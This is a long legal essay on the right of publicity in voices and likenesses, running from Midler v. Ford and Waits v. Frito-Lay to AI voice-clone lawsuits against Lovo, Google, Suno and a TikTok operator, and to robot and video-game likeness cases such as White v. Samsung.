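The trial judge compared the defendants' conduct to that of "the average thief", but could find no law against imitating a voice and gave them summary judgment. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *Bette Midler v. Ford Motor Company* (1988). Judge John Noonan first ruled out several grounds for Midler's claim. Ford had a license for the song, and imitating a record does not infringe copyright. A voice cannot be copyrighted, because copyright covers only works fixed in a lasting form. Section 3344 of California's Civil Code forbade the commercial use of a person's voice or likeness, but the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's, and Noonan read "likeness" to mean a visual image. Midler could not use Lahr's theory of unfair competition, because she did not make commercials and had lost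 no market to Ford.

Section 3344 did describe its remedies as "cumulative", which Noonan took to mean that common-law claims survived alongside it. A companion statute treated the rights of dead celebrities as property, and he reasoned by analogy that the common-law rights of the living were property too. He relied most on *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (1974), in which a cigarette commercial had shown a well-known racing driver in his car, with the number changed and a spoiler added. The driver's face was not visible, but some viewers recognized the car's markings and concluded that he was endorsing the cigarettes. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the tobacco company had invaded the driver's interest in his own identity.

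Noonan thought a voice was more personal than the trimmings of a car. "A voice is as distinctive and personal as a face," he wrote, noting that people know a friend on the telephone after a few words. The copyright cases had missed that listeners use a voice to tell who is there. But the comparison with a face was inexact, because the face in a photograph belongs to the person suing, while Midler's own voice was not in the commercial. Hedwig was closer to a look-alike. Noonan also asked why the agency would have approached Midler, or coached Hedwig, if Midler's voice was worth nothing. The agency's actions proved that the voice had value, but not that Midler owned every imitation of it. Noonan distinguished Sinatra's case on the ground that she had sued over a song, although she too had alleged that the singers imitated her voice.

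Noonan held only that a seller commits a tort in California by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. He expressly declined to say that every imitation in an advertisement was unlawful, and Midler still had to prove her case at trial. He was also a federal judge predicting state law, and his prediction could turn out to be wrong, as Frank's was in the baseball-card case.

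Salvo thought the ruling left the sound-alike business largely unharmed. He wanted more protection for performers and suggested a compulsory license that would let advertisers imitate a performer for a fee, much like the license Congress had given record makers in 1909.

### Tom Waits and the corn chips

Tom Waits had a gravelly singing voice and a well-publicized policy of refusing commercials. In 1988 the advertising agency Tracy-Locke based a radio commercial for SalsaRio Doritos on his song "Step Right Up", a parody of advertising. Executives at the agency and at Frito-Lay, which makes Doritos, turned down a singer with a deep, bluesy voice. Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had performed Waits's songs with his band for over ten years, got the job even though the musical director had warned him he sounded too much like Waits. At the recording session the producer asked Carter to tone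 down the imitation, but neither the client nor the creative team liked the result.

The agency knew about the Midler ruling, which was about three months old when the commercial aired. On the day of release, agency executive Robert Grossman spoke by phone for ten minutes with the agency's lawyer. The lawyer warned of a "high profile" risk of a lawsuit but thought the suit would fail because the law does not protect a style of music. Grossman had told him that the commercial captured the feeling of Waits's music but hadn't mentioned that the singer sounded like Waits. The agency had a second version ready with a different singer, but Grossman recommended Carter's and promised that the agency would cover Frito-Lay's losses if Waits sued.

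Waits sued, and a jury found for him in 1990. The Ninth Circuit upheld nearly all of the verdict in *Tom Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992). At trial, the defendants used the lawyer's distinction between style and voice. They admitted copying Waits's style, such as his phrasing, mood and timing, but denied copying his voice. Waits's attorney agreed that anyone could use the style. Voice and style are hard to separate by ear, but the trial judge gave the jury a workable test, which was whether people familiar with Waits's voice had believed he was singing. It was not enough that the singer reminded them of him. Numerous witnesses testified that they had believed it was Waits. The Ninth Circuit noted that this instruction in effect added actual confusion to the elements in Midler's case, but it did not decide whether the law required it. A later plaintiff might therefore win without proving that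 anyone was fooled.

The defendants also argued that federal law displaced the voice tort. In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989), the Supreme Court had cited the lamp cases in striking down a Florida statute that protected boat-hull designs forever. Judge Boochever replied that the Court had warned in *Bonito Boats* against reading the lamp cases broadly, and that after those cases it had allowed states to protect recordings in *Goldstein* and a performer's act in *Zacchini*. Section 301 of the Copyright Act also displaces state rights equivalent to copyright, but according to a congressional report on the Act, publicity claims would survive if they contained elements "different in kind" from copyright infringement. Unlike a copyright owner suing over a song, Waits had to prove that his voice was distinctive and widely known, and that the defendants had imitated it on purpose.

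The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation: $100,000 for the market value of his services, $75,000 for damage to his goodwill and future publicity value, and $200,000 for hurt feelings. He testified that he had spent days on the phone telling friends that he was not the singer. Hurt feelings accounted for more than half of the compensation, even though Frank had designed the right of publicity in 1953 for people who did not mind appearing in advertisements.

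The jury added $2 million in punitive damages, $1.5 million of it against the agency. Courts usually refuse punitive damages when the right is new, and the defendants argued that Midler's case was too recent and too vague to have warned them. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the people responsible for the commercial had known about the ruling and taken a calculated risk. The first advertiser to test an unsettled question therefore faces less risk of punitive damages than one who does the same thing after a court has ruled.

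Waits also won $100,000 under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, because the commercial falsely implied that he endorsed the chips. The court agreed that a celebrity could bring such a claim without competing with the advertiser. It canceled the award only because the money duplicated the market price he had already received, which Waits did not contest. The court let him keep his attorneys' fees.

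### A tribute band, an unknown actor and an unlucky singer

A tribute band singer who sounds exactly like Midler probably commits no tort by performing, though recording a song for a car company would be riskier. Noonan limited his rule to selling a product, and he started from the principle that the First Amendment protects "informative or cultural" uses of a person's identity. Even if a concert ticket counts as a product, its buyers know they won't hear Midler, so Waits would have lost on such facts under the instructions his own jury received. Carter had imitated Waits on stage for years, and Waits sued only over the commercial.

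A little-known actor whose voice an advertiser imitates would probably lose. Noonan's rule mentions only professional singers, but limiting it to them would be hard to justify when his own example was a friend on the telephone. The actor's lack of fame is a greater obstacle. The trial judge in Waits's case told the jury that a voice was widely known if a large number of people knew it across a relatively large area. The defendants wanted to exclude singers whom only their fans would recognize. The Ninth Circuit refused, reasoning that fame is relative and that a less famous singer would receive less money, but it accepted that a voice only a few people could identify would not qualify. Requiring fame makes sense if the tort protects the market value of a voice, but it is harder to reconcile with the comparison of a voice to a face, because an unknown actor's friends recognize his voice on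 the phone as easily as Midler's friends recognize hers.

The seller must imitate the voice deliberately, so an accidental resemblance is not enough. In Lahr's case, the First Circuit had doubted that an ordinary singer could be liable even for a deliberate resemblance. Midler and Waits could prove intent easily because the agencies had chosen and coached singers to sound like them. A harder case would be an advertiser that auditions fifty people and picks the one whose natural voice happens to sound like a star's. That singer isn't imitating anyone, but the advertiser still gets the voice it wanted, and neither court decided whether it would be liable. The star might do better under the Lanham Act, where the main question is whether consumers are likely to be confused and the advertiser's intent is only part of the evidence.

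### The singer's voice and the record company's recording

Both Ford and Frito-Lay objected that the voice tort lets a state forbid what Congress chose to allow. The objection has some force. Hedwig was told to match a particular record, which section 114(b) allows, and Ford had a license to use the song. If the original singer can veto that use, the song's owner has less to sell. The Ninth Circuit answered that the wrong was using Midler's identity to sell cars, whatever song Hedwig sang. That answer is persuasive for advertisements, but less so when the complaint is about the music itself.

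The Ninth Circuit limited this tort in *Debra Laws v. Sony Music Entertainment, Inc.* (2006). Laws had recorded "Very Special" in 1981 under a contract that gave her record company, Elektra, the copyright. In 2002 Elektra's agent licensed Sony to sample the recording in "All I Have", by Jennifer Lopez and L.L. Cool J. About ten seconds of Laws's singing opened the track, and shorter pieces repeated in the background. Nobody asked her permission or paid her. She sued under the common law and section 3344, and this time the voice was the plaintiff's own.

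The court held that federal copyright law displaced both claims. It asked whether copyright covers the subject of the state claim, and whether the state right is equivalent to a right that copyright gives. Midler and Waits had complained of imitations, and no copyrighted recording of theirs contained those performances. Laws objected to the use of her recording, so she was in effect trying to control a work that Elektra owned. The court distinguished an earlier case in which the retailer Abercrombie & Fitch bought a photograph of surfers, named them in its catalog and sold copies of the shirts they were wearing. Abercrombie suggested that the surfers endorsed its clothes, whereas Sony did not use Laws's name or voice in any promotional material. Patry (2006), in *9th Circuit and Right of Publicity*, welcomed the ruling as common sense.

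It looks odd that a famous singer can stop an advertiser from hiring an impersonator but may be unable to stop a record company from licensing her actual voice for someone else's song. Laws's contract makes the difference easier to defend. Elektra had promised not to license her recordings for advertising other products without her written consent, so she had been able to bargain over at least some uses of her voice. Midler had no contract with Ford and had refused to make one.

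## Does the voice rule reach AI clones?

Like Ula Hedwig's imitation of Bette Midler, an AI voice clone is a new performance that copies no existing recording. But a company needs recordings of real people to make one, much as Sony needed a recording of Debra Laws. Since 2025, judges in New York, California and Tokyo have accepted that a person may have rights against a synthetic imitation of their voice, although none of their rulings awarded money.

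### Recordings for "research purposes only"

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice-over actors in New York, sold recordings through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. Lehrman's buyer told him the recordings were for "research purposes only". Sage's buyer told her that she was reading test scripts for radio advertisements and that nobody outside the company would hear the recordings. Both actors asked for confirmation and got it. Lehrman earned $1,200 and Sage earned $400.

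The buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sells text-to-speech software by subscription. The law professor Tushnet recounts in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* that the actors later heard a podcast with a synthetic narrator that sounded identical to Lehrman. They brought sixteen claims, alleging that Lovo was selling clones of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman and had played Sage's real recordings beside her clone in a pitch to investors. In July 2025 Judge Oetken, of the federal district court in Manhattan, ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss in *Lehrman v. Lovo*, for which he had to assume that the actors' allegations were true.

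The contract claim needed no new law. New York requires some contracts to be in writing and signed. *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning*, by Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami of the law firm Skadden, reports that Oetken thought Fiverr messages could meet that requirement even when the sender used a screen name. Lehrman and Sage had written promises, whereas Mrs. Pollard had to ask a court to read one into her dealings with the photographer. But as with portraits, contract law would not have helped the actors against a stranger who cloned their voices from recordings on the internet.

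They also sued for fraud and lost, partly because the claim only repeated the broken promise and partly because they had not stated what their recordings were really worth.

### Why trademark and most of the copyright claims failed

Tom Waits had won under the Lanham Act because listeners thought he was endorsing corn chips. Lehrman and Sage argued that people would likewise connect them with Lovo. Judge Oetken accepted that even a non-celebrity's voice could work as a trademark. But in the endorsement cases, a famous person's identity had helped to sell something else, whereas Lovo's customers were buying the voices themselves. He compared the actors' claim to an attempt to trademark a product's design. He was also concerned that if Lehrman could sue over any voice that listeners might confuse with his, he could sue a young actor who happened to sound like him.

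The actors' false advertising claim under the Lanham Act also failed. Lovo had openly described the voices as clones, so the invented names deceived nobody about what the voices were. Lovo had also promised customers "all commercial rights", but Oetken held that even if the promise was false, it did not concern the nature or qualities of the product, as the Act requires.

Of the four copyright theories, only Sage's claim about Lovo's use of her actual recordings survived. Copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds, so a clone that reads a new script does not infringe it, even if it sounds exactly like the original speaker. Under the same rule, Hedwig's imitation of Midler for Ford did not infringe the copyright in Midler's recording. Because the clones did not infringe, Lovo could not be liable for helping its customers infringe.

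The actors also claimed that Lovo infringed their copyrights by training its software on their recordings. Oetken dismissed this claim because they had not explained what training was or how it involved copying, but he let them try again. Levi and colleagues note that Lovo offered only one sentence to support its defense that training was fair use, an exception in copyright law that allows some unlicensed copying. The ruling leaves open whether a company may train a model on a performer's recordings without permission.

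### An old privacy statute and a newer one for the dead

Lehrman and Sage could not rely on the tort from Midler, because New York's courts recognize no common-law right of publicity. They needed sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law, the statute the legislature passed after Abigail Roberson lost her case over the flour posters. The statute has covered voices since 1995.

Lovo's most interesting defense relied on a 2021 amendment in which New York separately protected dead performers against digital replicas. Lovo argued that the amendment showed the older sections did not cover replicas of the living. Judges often infer that a legislature that names one thing means to exclude others.

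Oetken rejected the argument because New York courts had held, shortly before the amendment was proposed, that the older sections already covered digital replicas of living people, at least visual ones. Nothing in the amendment or its history suggested that the legislature wanted to undo those rulings. He also thought "voice" was broader than "picture" because it does not refer to a particular medium. His reading makes better sense of the amendment than Lovo's. On Lovo's reading, a law meant to protect more performers would have left living ones worse off than dead ones. Oetken's reading is also much broader than the Supreme Court's reading of "copy" in the 1908 piano-roll case.

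Using invented names for the voices did not protect Lovo either. New York courts had dismissed suits by people who saw some of their own traits in a fictional character, but Lovo had allegedly taken the actors' actual voices. Oetken wrote that excusing Lovo because it had renamed them would open a "massive, judicially created loophole". He agreed that the statute gave the actors only one year to sue, but the software arguably replicated their voices again each time a customer used it, which could restart that period.

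The statute applies only to uses for advertising or trade. Lovo had used the voices in its investor presentation, tutorials and promotional articles, which was enough for the claim to proceed. Tushnet reads the New York cases as not covering the sale of the product itself, and finds Oetken unclear on this. If Tushnet is right, the actors may recover for Lovo's promotional videos but not for work lost when customers used Kyle Snow instead of hiring Lehrman, which is probably the larger loss.

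The consumer protection claim addressed that loss more directly. New York's statutes on deceptive business practices are broader than the Lanham Act and can cover false statements about legal rights. Lovo had told subscribers that they could use its voices commercially without restriction. Oetken thought this was misleading, since the subscribers could be liable to the actors under sections 50 and 51. He also accepted that Lovo could not have drawn away the actors' customers without presenting the clones as legal to use. Tushnet doubts that the two halves of the ruling are consistent, because if a federal claim about licensing would interfere with copyright law, a state claim might too.

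### A radio host and Google's podcast

David Greene co-hosted NPR's *Morning Edition*, which had some 13 million listeners, until 2020. In the fall of 2024 a former colleague emailed to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google. Google's NotebookLM could turn a user's documents into a podcast with two synthetic hosts, and the colleague thought the male host sounded very much like Greene. Greene listened and was "completely freaked out", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice, but now he says Google stole it* (2026).

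Greene sued Google in a California state court in January 2026 (Greene, 2026, *Complaint*). He alleged that Google had trained its software on his broadcasts and that, whatever method it used, it had deliberately made the host sound like him. He sued under the common-law right of publicity and section 3344, the California statute that had not helped Midler, and also for unfair competition and unjust enrichment. Google called the allegations baseless and said the voice was based on a professional actor it had hired.

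In March Google moved the case to federal court. It argued that Greene was really complaining about the copying of his broadcasts, so federal copyright law displaced his state claims. The same argument had defeated Debra Laws, and it had some basis in Greene's own allegations, which began with the theft of his recordings. Google (2026) also reserved all its other defenses.

Judge Charles Breyer sent the case back to state court in July. His *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) distinguished what went into the software from what came out of it. Even if the product was made by copying, Greene was objecting that it talked like him. Laws, by contrast, had sued over a recording that contained the entire performance at issue. Breyer reasoned that no recording can contain an entire voice, because a voice is not fixed the way a taped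 performance is. Google replied that Midler's case involved a human mimic, but Breyer found that this made no difference and described Greene's claims as "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor".

That is the clearest statement so far that Midler's rule can cover a machine, but Breyer made it while deciding which court should hear the case. Federal judges must resolve doubts on that question in favor of the state court, and Google had the burden of proof. Breyer did not consider Google's separate argument that Greene had no valid claim under California law. He also warned that if Greene was claiming that the copying itself was an unfair business practice, copyright law would displace that part of the suit.

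Google then filed a demurrer in state court, which the judge overruled in October, according to *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026). Google must now answer the claims, which Greene still has to prove.

Greene's two publicity claims may conflict. Noonan held in Midler's case that section 3344 did not apply because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. If an actor supplied the NotebookLM voice, Google can make the same argument, and Greene would have to rely on the common law. If Google built the voice from his broadcasts, he has a better argument that it used his own voice, as section 3344 requires. But the more his case depends on those broadcasts, the more it resembles Laws's. Breyer's distinction between inputs and outputs would let him avoid that problem if the state courts accept it.

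### How can a plaintiff prove that a model imitated someone?

Midler and Waits could prove intent from the way the advertising agencies had hired their imitators. An AI company may leave no such evidence. Developers train a speech model on recordings of many people, and it learns to produce speech that none of them recorded. The model's voice can resemble a particular broadcaster's because the company copied him, because it hired an actor who sounds like him, or because the model learned a way of talking that many broadcasters share. Only the first requires his recordings, and the last can happen without any intent to imitate him.

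Greene tried to narrow the possibilities with forensic software. A voice-recognition company compared his broadcasts with the synthetic host and reported scores of 53 to 60 percent, on a scale from minus 100 to 100. Its chief executive concluded that Google had trained the model on Greene's voice. The scores do not establish that, because they measure how similar two voices are, and an actor who naturally sounded like Greene could also score well. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that people usually use such tools to match one human voice with another.

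The company's comparison with other NPR hosts is more useful. None of them scored above 35 percent, which suggests that the voice resembles Greene's in particular and not just the public radio style. Greene needs this evidence because one of the reviews he cites described the podcast as having the "flow and cadence of your typical NPR explainer", which helps Google at least as much as it helps him. Adam Eisgrau of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the newspaper that Greene might lose if a jury heard only a typical anchor's delivery that the software had learned from a large data set.

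Frito-Lay tried to distinguish voice from style, and that distinction may help Google more than it helped Frito-Lay. Waits's lawyer had conceded that anyone could copy a performer's phrasing and timing. Greene alleges that the host copies his cadence and mannerisms as well as his sound, and he recognized its occasional "uhhs" and "likes".

Listeners' reactions may be Greene's best evidence. Mike Pesca, a podcaster who had worked with him at NPR, identified the voice immediately and assumed that Google had paid Greene. Other listeners, however, heard the technology podcaster Leo Laporte or the hosts of the comedy podcast *Armchair Expert*. The confusion also differs from that in Waits's case, where friends thought he had sung in the commercial. People who use NotebookLM know that they are hearing software, and at most they will think, like Pesca, that Greene agreed to the use of his voice.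 That would be reasonable, since other companies do pay for celebrity voices. Greene notes that the text-to-speech company Speechify licensed Snoop Dogg's and Gwyneth Paltrow's.

Hervey and Buckley (2026), in *The Sound of a Lawsuit*, expect the case to depend on Google's training data and its "knowing use" of the voice. Now that the demurrer has failed, Greene can use discovery to request Google's records, such as its list of training recordings, its contract with the actor, any instructions it gave him and any messages about why it chose him. If Google did hire an actor, much will depend on whether anyone told him to sound like Greene or picked him because he already did. Noonan's rule gives no clear answer in the second situation.

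A court could decide that a company imitates someone deliberately if it learns of a strong resemblance and keeps selling the voice, which may make intent easier to prove. An advertising agency records a commercial once, but a company can change a synthetic voice at any time. A reviewer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, wrote in October 2024 that the host sounded "eerily" like Greene, and Greene alleges that it was still the default voice when he sued fifteen months later. Such a decision would extend Midler's rule, and it would be hard on an actor whose natural voice is the disputed one.

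### Typing a musician's name into Suno

The question of deliberate imitation changes when the customer requests it. Suno's software generates songs from written requests. In August 2026, four musicians led by the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell filed a proposed class action against the company in federal court in Massachusetts (Isbell, Lowery and colleagues, 2026). They accuse it of exploiting musicians' identities and rely on Illinois statutes on publicity rights and biometric information, among other laws. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports their allegation that a user can type in an artist's name and get songs, descriptions and cover art that evoke that artist.

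In early November, Suno asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that the user writes the request, that its software replaces artists' names with descriptions of a genre, and that nobody owns a style. The musicians then amended their complaint, adding sixteen more acts, including The Chicks. On November 25 the judge denied Suno's motion "in light of the amended complaint". The denial was procedural, because the motion addressed a complaint that had since been replaced. Suno can make the same arguments again, and no judge has yet decided whether they are right.

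The argument about users is the newest of the three. Ford chose to imitate Midler's voice, but Suno can say that it left such choices to its millions of customers. That argument is weaker if the musicians can prove that Suno's software responds to an artist's name with that artist's recognizable voice, since a company that builds such a feature presumably expects people to use it. If the software does turn the name into a genre first, a resemblance would be harder to blame on the company.

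The amended complaint also covers a newer model, v6, which Suno says it trained only on licensed music. A license might not settle the matter, since Ford had licensed the song when it hired Hedwig and still lost in the Ninth Circuit. Isbell and colleagues argue that musicians license their identities separately from their recordings, usually for merchandise they control. Sony's license from Elektra protected it from Debra Laws, but she objected to the use of the recording itself. A new song in a familiar voice is closer to what Ford did, at least if the Massachusetts court follows Breyer's reasoning, which does not bind it.

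### A right without a remedy in Tokyo

Japan has no statute on rights in a voice. Its Supreme Court recognized publicity rights in names and portraits in 2012, and in September 2026 the Tokyo District Court had to decide whether to extend this judge-made right to voices. Kenjiro Tsuda, a well-known anime voice actor, had sued TikTok's operator to remove more than 180 videos that used an AI clone of his voice. The account that posted them had over 200,000 followers.

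The judges compared a voice to a portrait, calling it "symbolic of individual personality". They concluded that using someone's voice without permission to profit from its commercial appeal can infringe publicity rights, which press reports described as a first for Japan. Noonan had made nearly the same comparison in Midler's case, but it fits Tsuda's case better because the clone reproduced his own voice, with no other person speaking.

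Tsuda still lost because the account and its videos had already disappeared, leaving nothing to delete. The court did not decide whether anyone had infringed his rights. Under common law standards, its statement about voices would be an aside, since he would have lost without it. The case also shows that asking only for removal is weak, because whoever runs such an account can close it before judgment and open another. A claim for damages against that person would survive the closure. The Tokyo Ticker reports that the Japanese government is now considering whether to mention voices explicitly in its unfair competition law.

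### Which parts of Midler's rule still fit?

Noonan's rule covers a seller who deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The word "imitates" easily covers AI clones, at least if other judges agree with Breyer that it does not matter whether a person or a machine does the imitating. The word "singer" does not cover Greene, who talks for a living, but Noonan's reasoning does not depend on music.

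The requirement that the voice be widely known fits AI clones much less well. In 1985 an advertiser had reason to imitate only famous performers, because it could hire an unknown one for a few hundred dollars. But Lovo allegedly sold Lehrman's clone under an invented name and advertised its "upbeat tone and slightly faster talking speed". Customers could use the clone instead of hiring Lehrman whether or not he was famous. Midler's tort protects the value of fame, so it offers little to performers whose voices are useful but not widely known. Greene can probably satisfy the requirement, but most voice actors cannot. Many have also signed contracts that license their voices for a wide range of uses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In August 2026 Google and Meta were asking federal judges to dismiss suits by audiobook narrators and others who say the companies used their voices to develop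 AI, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). New York's statute fits such plaintiffs better, because Lehrman and Sage had to allege only that listeners would recognize them.

Deliberate imitation is easy to show when a company buys recordings from one actor and advertises the clone as a near-perfect copy, as Lovo allegedly did. Deliberate imitation is the weakest part of Greene's case. In Suno's case, the parties disagree about whether the company or its users are imitating.

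The last requirement, that the imitation help "to sell a product", implies that the voice and the product are different things. The imitation in Midler helped sell cars, whereas Lovo sells the voices themselves, a fact that also defeated the actors' trademark claim. Noonan's words are broad enough to cover a company that sells the imitation itself, and it would be strange if a carmaker owed Midler damages for one commercial while a software company could sell her voice to every carmaker without owing her anything. But if a court limited the tort to advertising, a company could avoid liability by keeping its clones out of its own promotions. Greene has prepared for this by alleging that Google used the voice in product demonstrations and promotional blog posts as well as in NotebookLM.

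Greene has also prepared for a free-speech defense. Noonan thought the First Amendment protected "informative or cultural" uses of a person's identity, and a podcast that explains a user's documents is at least informative. Greene answers that he is suing over the use of his voice to sell subscriptions, whatever the podcasts are about. Lovo did not raise the First Amendment, so Oetken did not have to decide how far it protects a synthetic voice that customers can use for any script.

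## When does a machine-made likeness count as the person?

California's section 3344 forbids knowingly using another person's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" to advertise or sell something without consent. It does not define how closely a picture must resemble someone to be a likeness. American courts extended protection well beyond faces, and in 1992 one allowed a game-show hostess to sue over a robot that evoked her. To keep performers from suing every artist or game designer who borrowed from them, California's courts have since 2001 asked what the artist added. Judges are now applying both lines of cases to software that makes or alters pictures of people.

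### From a racing car to a robot

When Judge Noonan ruled for Bette Midler, he relied on the case of Lothar Motschenbacher, the racing driver whom viewers recognized by the markings on his car. Motschenbacher was sitting in the car, but in *Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets* (1983), the celebrity did not appear. A Michigan company had named its toilets after the words that introduced Johnny Carson on *The Tonight Show* and added the slogan "The World's Foremost Commodian". The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the company had taken Carson's identity even though it had not used his full name or picture. The majority thought the company could legally have sold a "J. W. Carson Portable Toilet", because those words would not have made people think of the entertainer. Judge Cornelia Kennedy dissented because she did not want celebrities to remove common phrases from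 public use by becoming associated with them.

A Samsung magazine advertisement for video recorders showed a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewelry, turning a letter on what looked like the set of *Wheel of Fortune*. The caption read "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." The joke was that the recorder would still work after a machine had replaced the show's hostess, Vanna White. Samsung and its agency called it the "Vanna White" ad. They had paid the other celebrities in the series but did not pay White or ask her permission.

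In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992), all three Ninth Circuit judges agreed that the robot was not White's "likeness" under section 3344, because it had mechanical features instead of hers. Two of them still let her take a common-law claim to a jury. Judge Goodwin reasoned that earlier courts had mentioned only names and likenesses because earlier defendants had used those. If the law listed nine forbidden ways to take an identity, he wrote, a clever advertiser would find a tenth. Such a list would also protect the biggest stars least, since advertisers can evoke them most easily without a name or a face. He gave the example of a bald, dark-skinned robot in a red basketball uniform with the number 23, dunking with its tongue out. Any sports fan would think of Michael Jordan, though no single detail identified him. Likewise, many women had blond hair and wore long gowns,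 but only White did so while turning letters on the *Wheel of Fortune* set.

Judge Alarcon, dissenting in part, found no California court that had upheld such a claim without a name or likeness. He noted that the legislature had added voices and signatures to section 3344 in 1984, but not identity in general. Lovo later drew a similar inference from New York's amendment on dead performers. The inference is not very strong in California, because section 3344 leaves common-law claims in place. Alarcon's better argument was that the advertisements in the earlier cases had led people to believe the celebrity was taking part, but nobody could mistake a metal robot for White. He also thought White was confusing herself with her role. He warned that the majority's reasoning would let Clint Eastwood sue anyone who played a tall, soft-spoken cowboy.

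### A right to stop people from being reminded of you?

Samsung asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.*, but the court refused. Judge Kozinski (1993), in a dissent joined by two colleagues, accused the majority of making it a tort to remind the public of a celebrity.

Kozinski started from the principle that intellectual property law forbids only particular kinds of copying. Anyone may write a novel about an idealistic prosecutor on trial for a crime he did not commit, even if it reminds readers of *Presumed Innocent*. He argued that the game board, not the robot, made people think of White. Nobody would have thought of her without the board, and a monkey in a wig and gown beside it would have evoked her just as well. He concluded that the majority had given her a right over "what she does for a living".

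He also objected that White's new right lacked the limits of copyright, which expires, allows fair use and leaves ideas free for others because every exclusive right restricts later creators. The new right could even override the limits Congress had put in copyright law. Nobody can parody *Star Wars*, for example, without evoking Harrison Ford, and Adam West had sued over a Batman commercial even though its makers had a license from the owner of the Batman copyright. The right also reached across state lines. A Florida advertiser might have to pay because a character in its commercial reminded people in Reno of a local news anchor who lived in California, even if the advertiser had never heard of him.

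Kozinski's last objection was that the majority had not applied the First Amendment test for restrictions on advertising. Advertising gets less protection than other speech, but the Supreme Court still requires judges to ask whether a restriction serves a substantial state interest, does so directly, and is narrow enough. Kozinski also doubted that anyone could separate advertising from entertainment, since *Saturday Night Live* uses celebrities to make money too.

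Goodwin had answered part of this argument a year earlier, in reply to Alarcon. He confined his ruling to advertisements that exploit a celebrity's fame, which he argued work only if they evoke the celebrity. Samsung could have used a generic hostess without being liable, but the advertisement would have been less funny. Goodwin expected the First Amendment to defeat most claims over parody outside advertising. He described the difference between a parody and a knock-off as "the difference between fun and profit", and the main message of Samsung's advertisement was to buy its recorders.

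This is why Samsung should have paid White as it paid the others. Kozinski's monkey example is also a weaker objection than it looks, because surroundings can identify a person, as Motschenbacher's car did. But Goodwin said little about the show's owners and gave later judges no test for when a parody was safe. A jury awarded White $403,000 in 1994, according to the University of Oregon's *Right to Publicity*.

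Host International had a license from Paramount, which owned the television comedy *Cheers*, to open airport bars modeled on the show. It put two robots in them, named Bob and Hank, that resembled the regular customers Norm and Cliff. George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, who had played those characters, sued. In *Wendt v. Host International* (1997), the Ninth Circuit held that actors keep the rights to their own faces when they play fictional characters, and that a jury should decide whether the robots looked like the actors. If they did, Paramount's license to use the characters did not protect Host. These robots had human features, so they could also be "likenesses" under section 3344. Kozinski dissented again when the court refused to rehear the case.

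### What has the artist added?

In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), California's Supreme Court set a limit on publicity rights. Gary Saderup had sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, and the company that owned the dead comedians' publicity rights sued him under California's statute for deceased celebrities. The court wanted to protect art without extending that protection to everyone who printed a famous face. It asked whether the celebrity's likeness was one of the "raw materials" of an original work or its "very sum and substance". A work that adds significant expression to a likeness is transformative, and the First Amendment protects it. In a close case, a court can also ask whether the work sells mainly because of the celebrity's fame or because of the artist's creativity, skill and reputation.

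Saderup drew well, but the judges said they were not judging artistic quality. He had used his skill to make conventional portraits, so he owed his profits of $75,000. The court thought Andy Warhol's celebrity silkscreens might be protected because they commented on fame itself. It took the idea of transformation from fair use in copyright, where judges compare a new work with an older one. The comparison is awkward for a face, which is not a work and has no author, but it does help identify pictures that compete with the celebrity's own merchandise.

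Two years later the same court applied the test to a comic book. The musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter, brothers with long white hair and albino features, sued over Johnny and Edgar Autumn, villains who were half human and half worm. In *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), the court ruled for the publisher because the artists had turned the brothers into fanciful characters in a larger story, and the drawings would not have satisfied fans who wanted a picture of the Winters. The court did not need to decide whether the comic was a parody of the brothers.

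*Kirby v. Sega* (2006) was a closer case. Kierin Kirby, the singer of Deee-Lite, claimed that Sega had copied her to create Ulala, a dancing twenty-fifth-century reporter in a video game. Ulala had pink hair and platform shoes, and her name sounded like Kirby's catchphrase "ooh la la". A California appeals court found the two similar enough for a jury to conclude that Sega had imitated Kirby. But it also found that Ulala differed in build, costume, dance moves and her role as a space reporter, and it ruled for Sega without a trial. Kirby had to pay Sega's legal fees because section 3344 awards them to the winning side.

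The rock group No Doubt had agreed to appear in Activision's game *Band Hero*, and its members had posed for the animators. They then learned that players could unlock their avatars, the computer-made figures that players control, and have them perform songs the band had not approved. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), another California appeals court ruled for the band. Activision had added fanciful stages and original programming, but the avatars still looked like the musicians and still performed rock songs. Ulala had been a new character, while these avatars depicted the band members themselves.

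Electronic Arts (EA) then lost two appeals over one series of college football games. EA had left out the players' names but matched their avatars to them closely. Ryan Hart, a Rutgers quarterback, found his jersey number, height, weight, home state and left wristband in the game. In *Hart v. Electronic Arts* (2013), the Third Circuit adopted California's test for New Jersey claims and ruled for Hart by two votes to one. It found that the avatar played college football, as Hart had, in the kind of stadium where he had played. Users could change the avatar's appearance, but the court did not think EA could escape liability by adding an editing tool to a realistic copy.

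Sam Keller, a former quarterback at Arizona State and Nebraska, brought the other suit. The Ninth Circuit ruled for him by the same margin two months later, in the case that later decisions call *In re NCAA*. Both courts decided only that EA could not end the suits with this defense, not that it had to pay. EA later settled.

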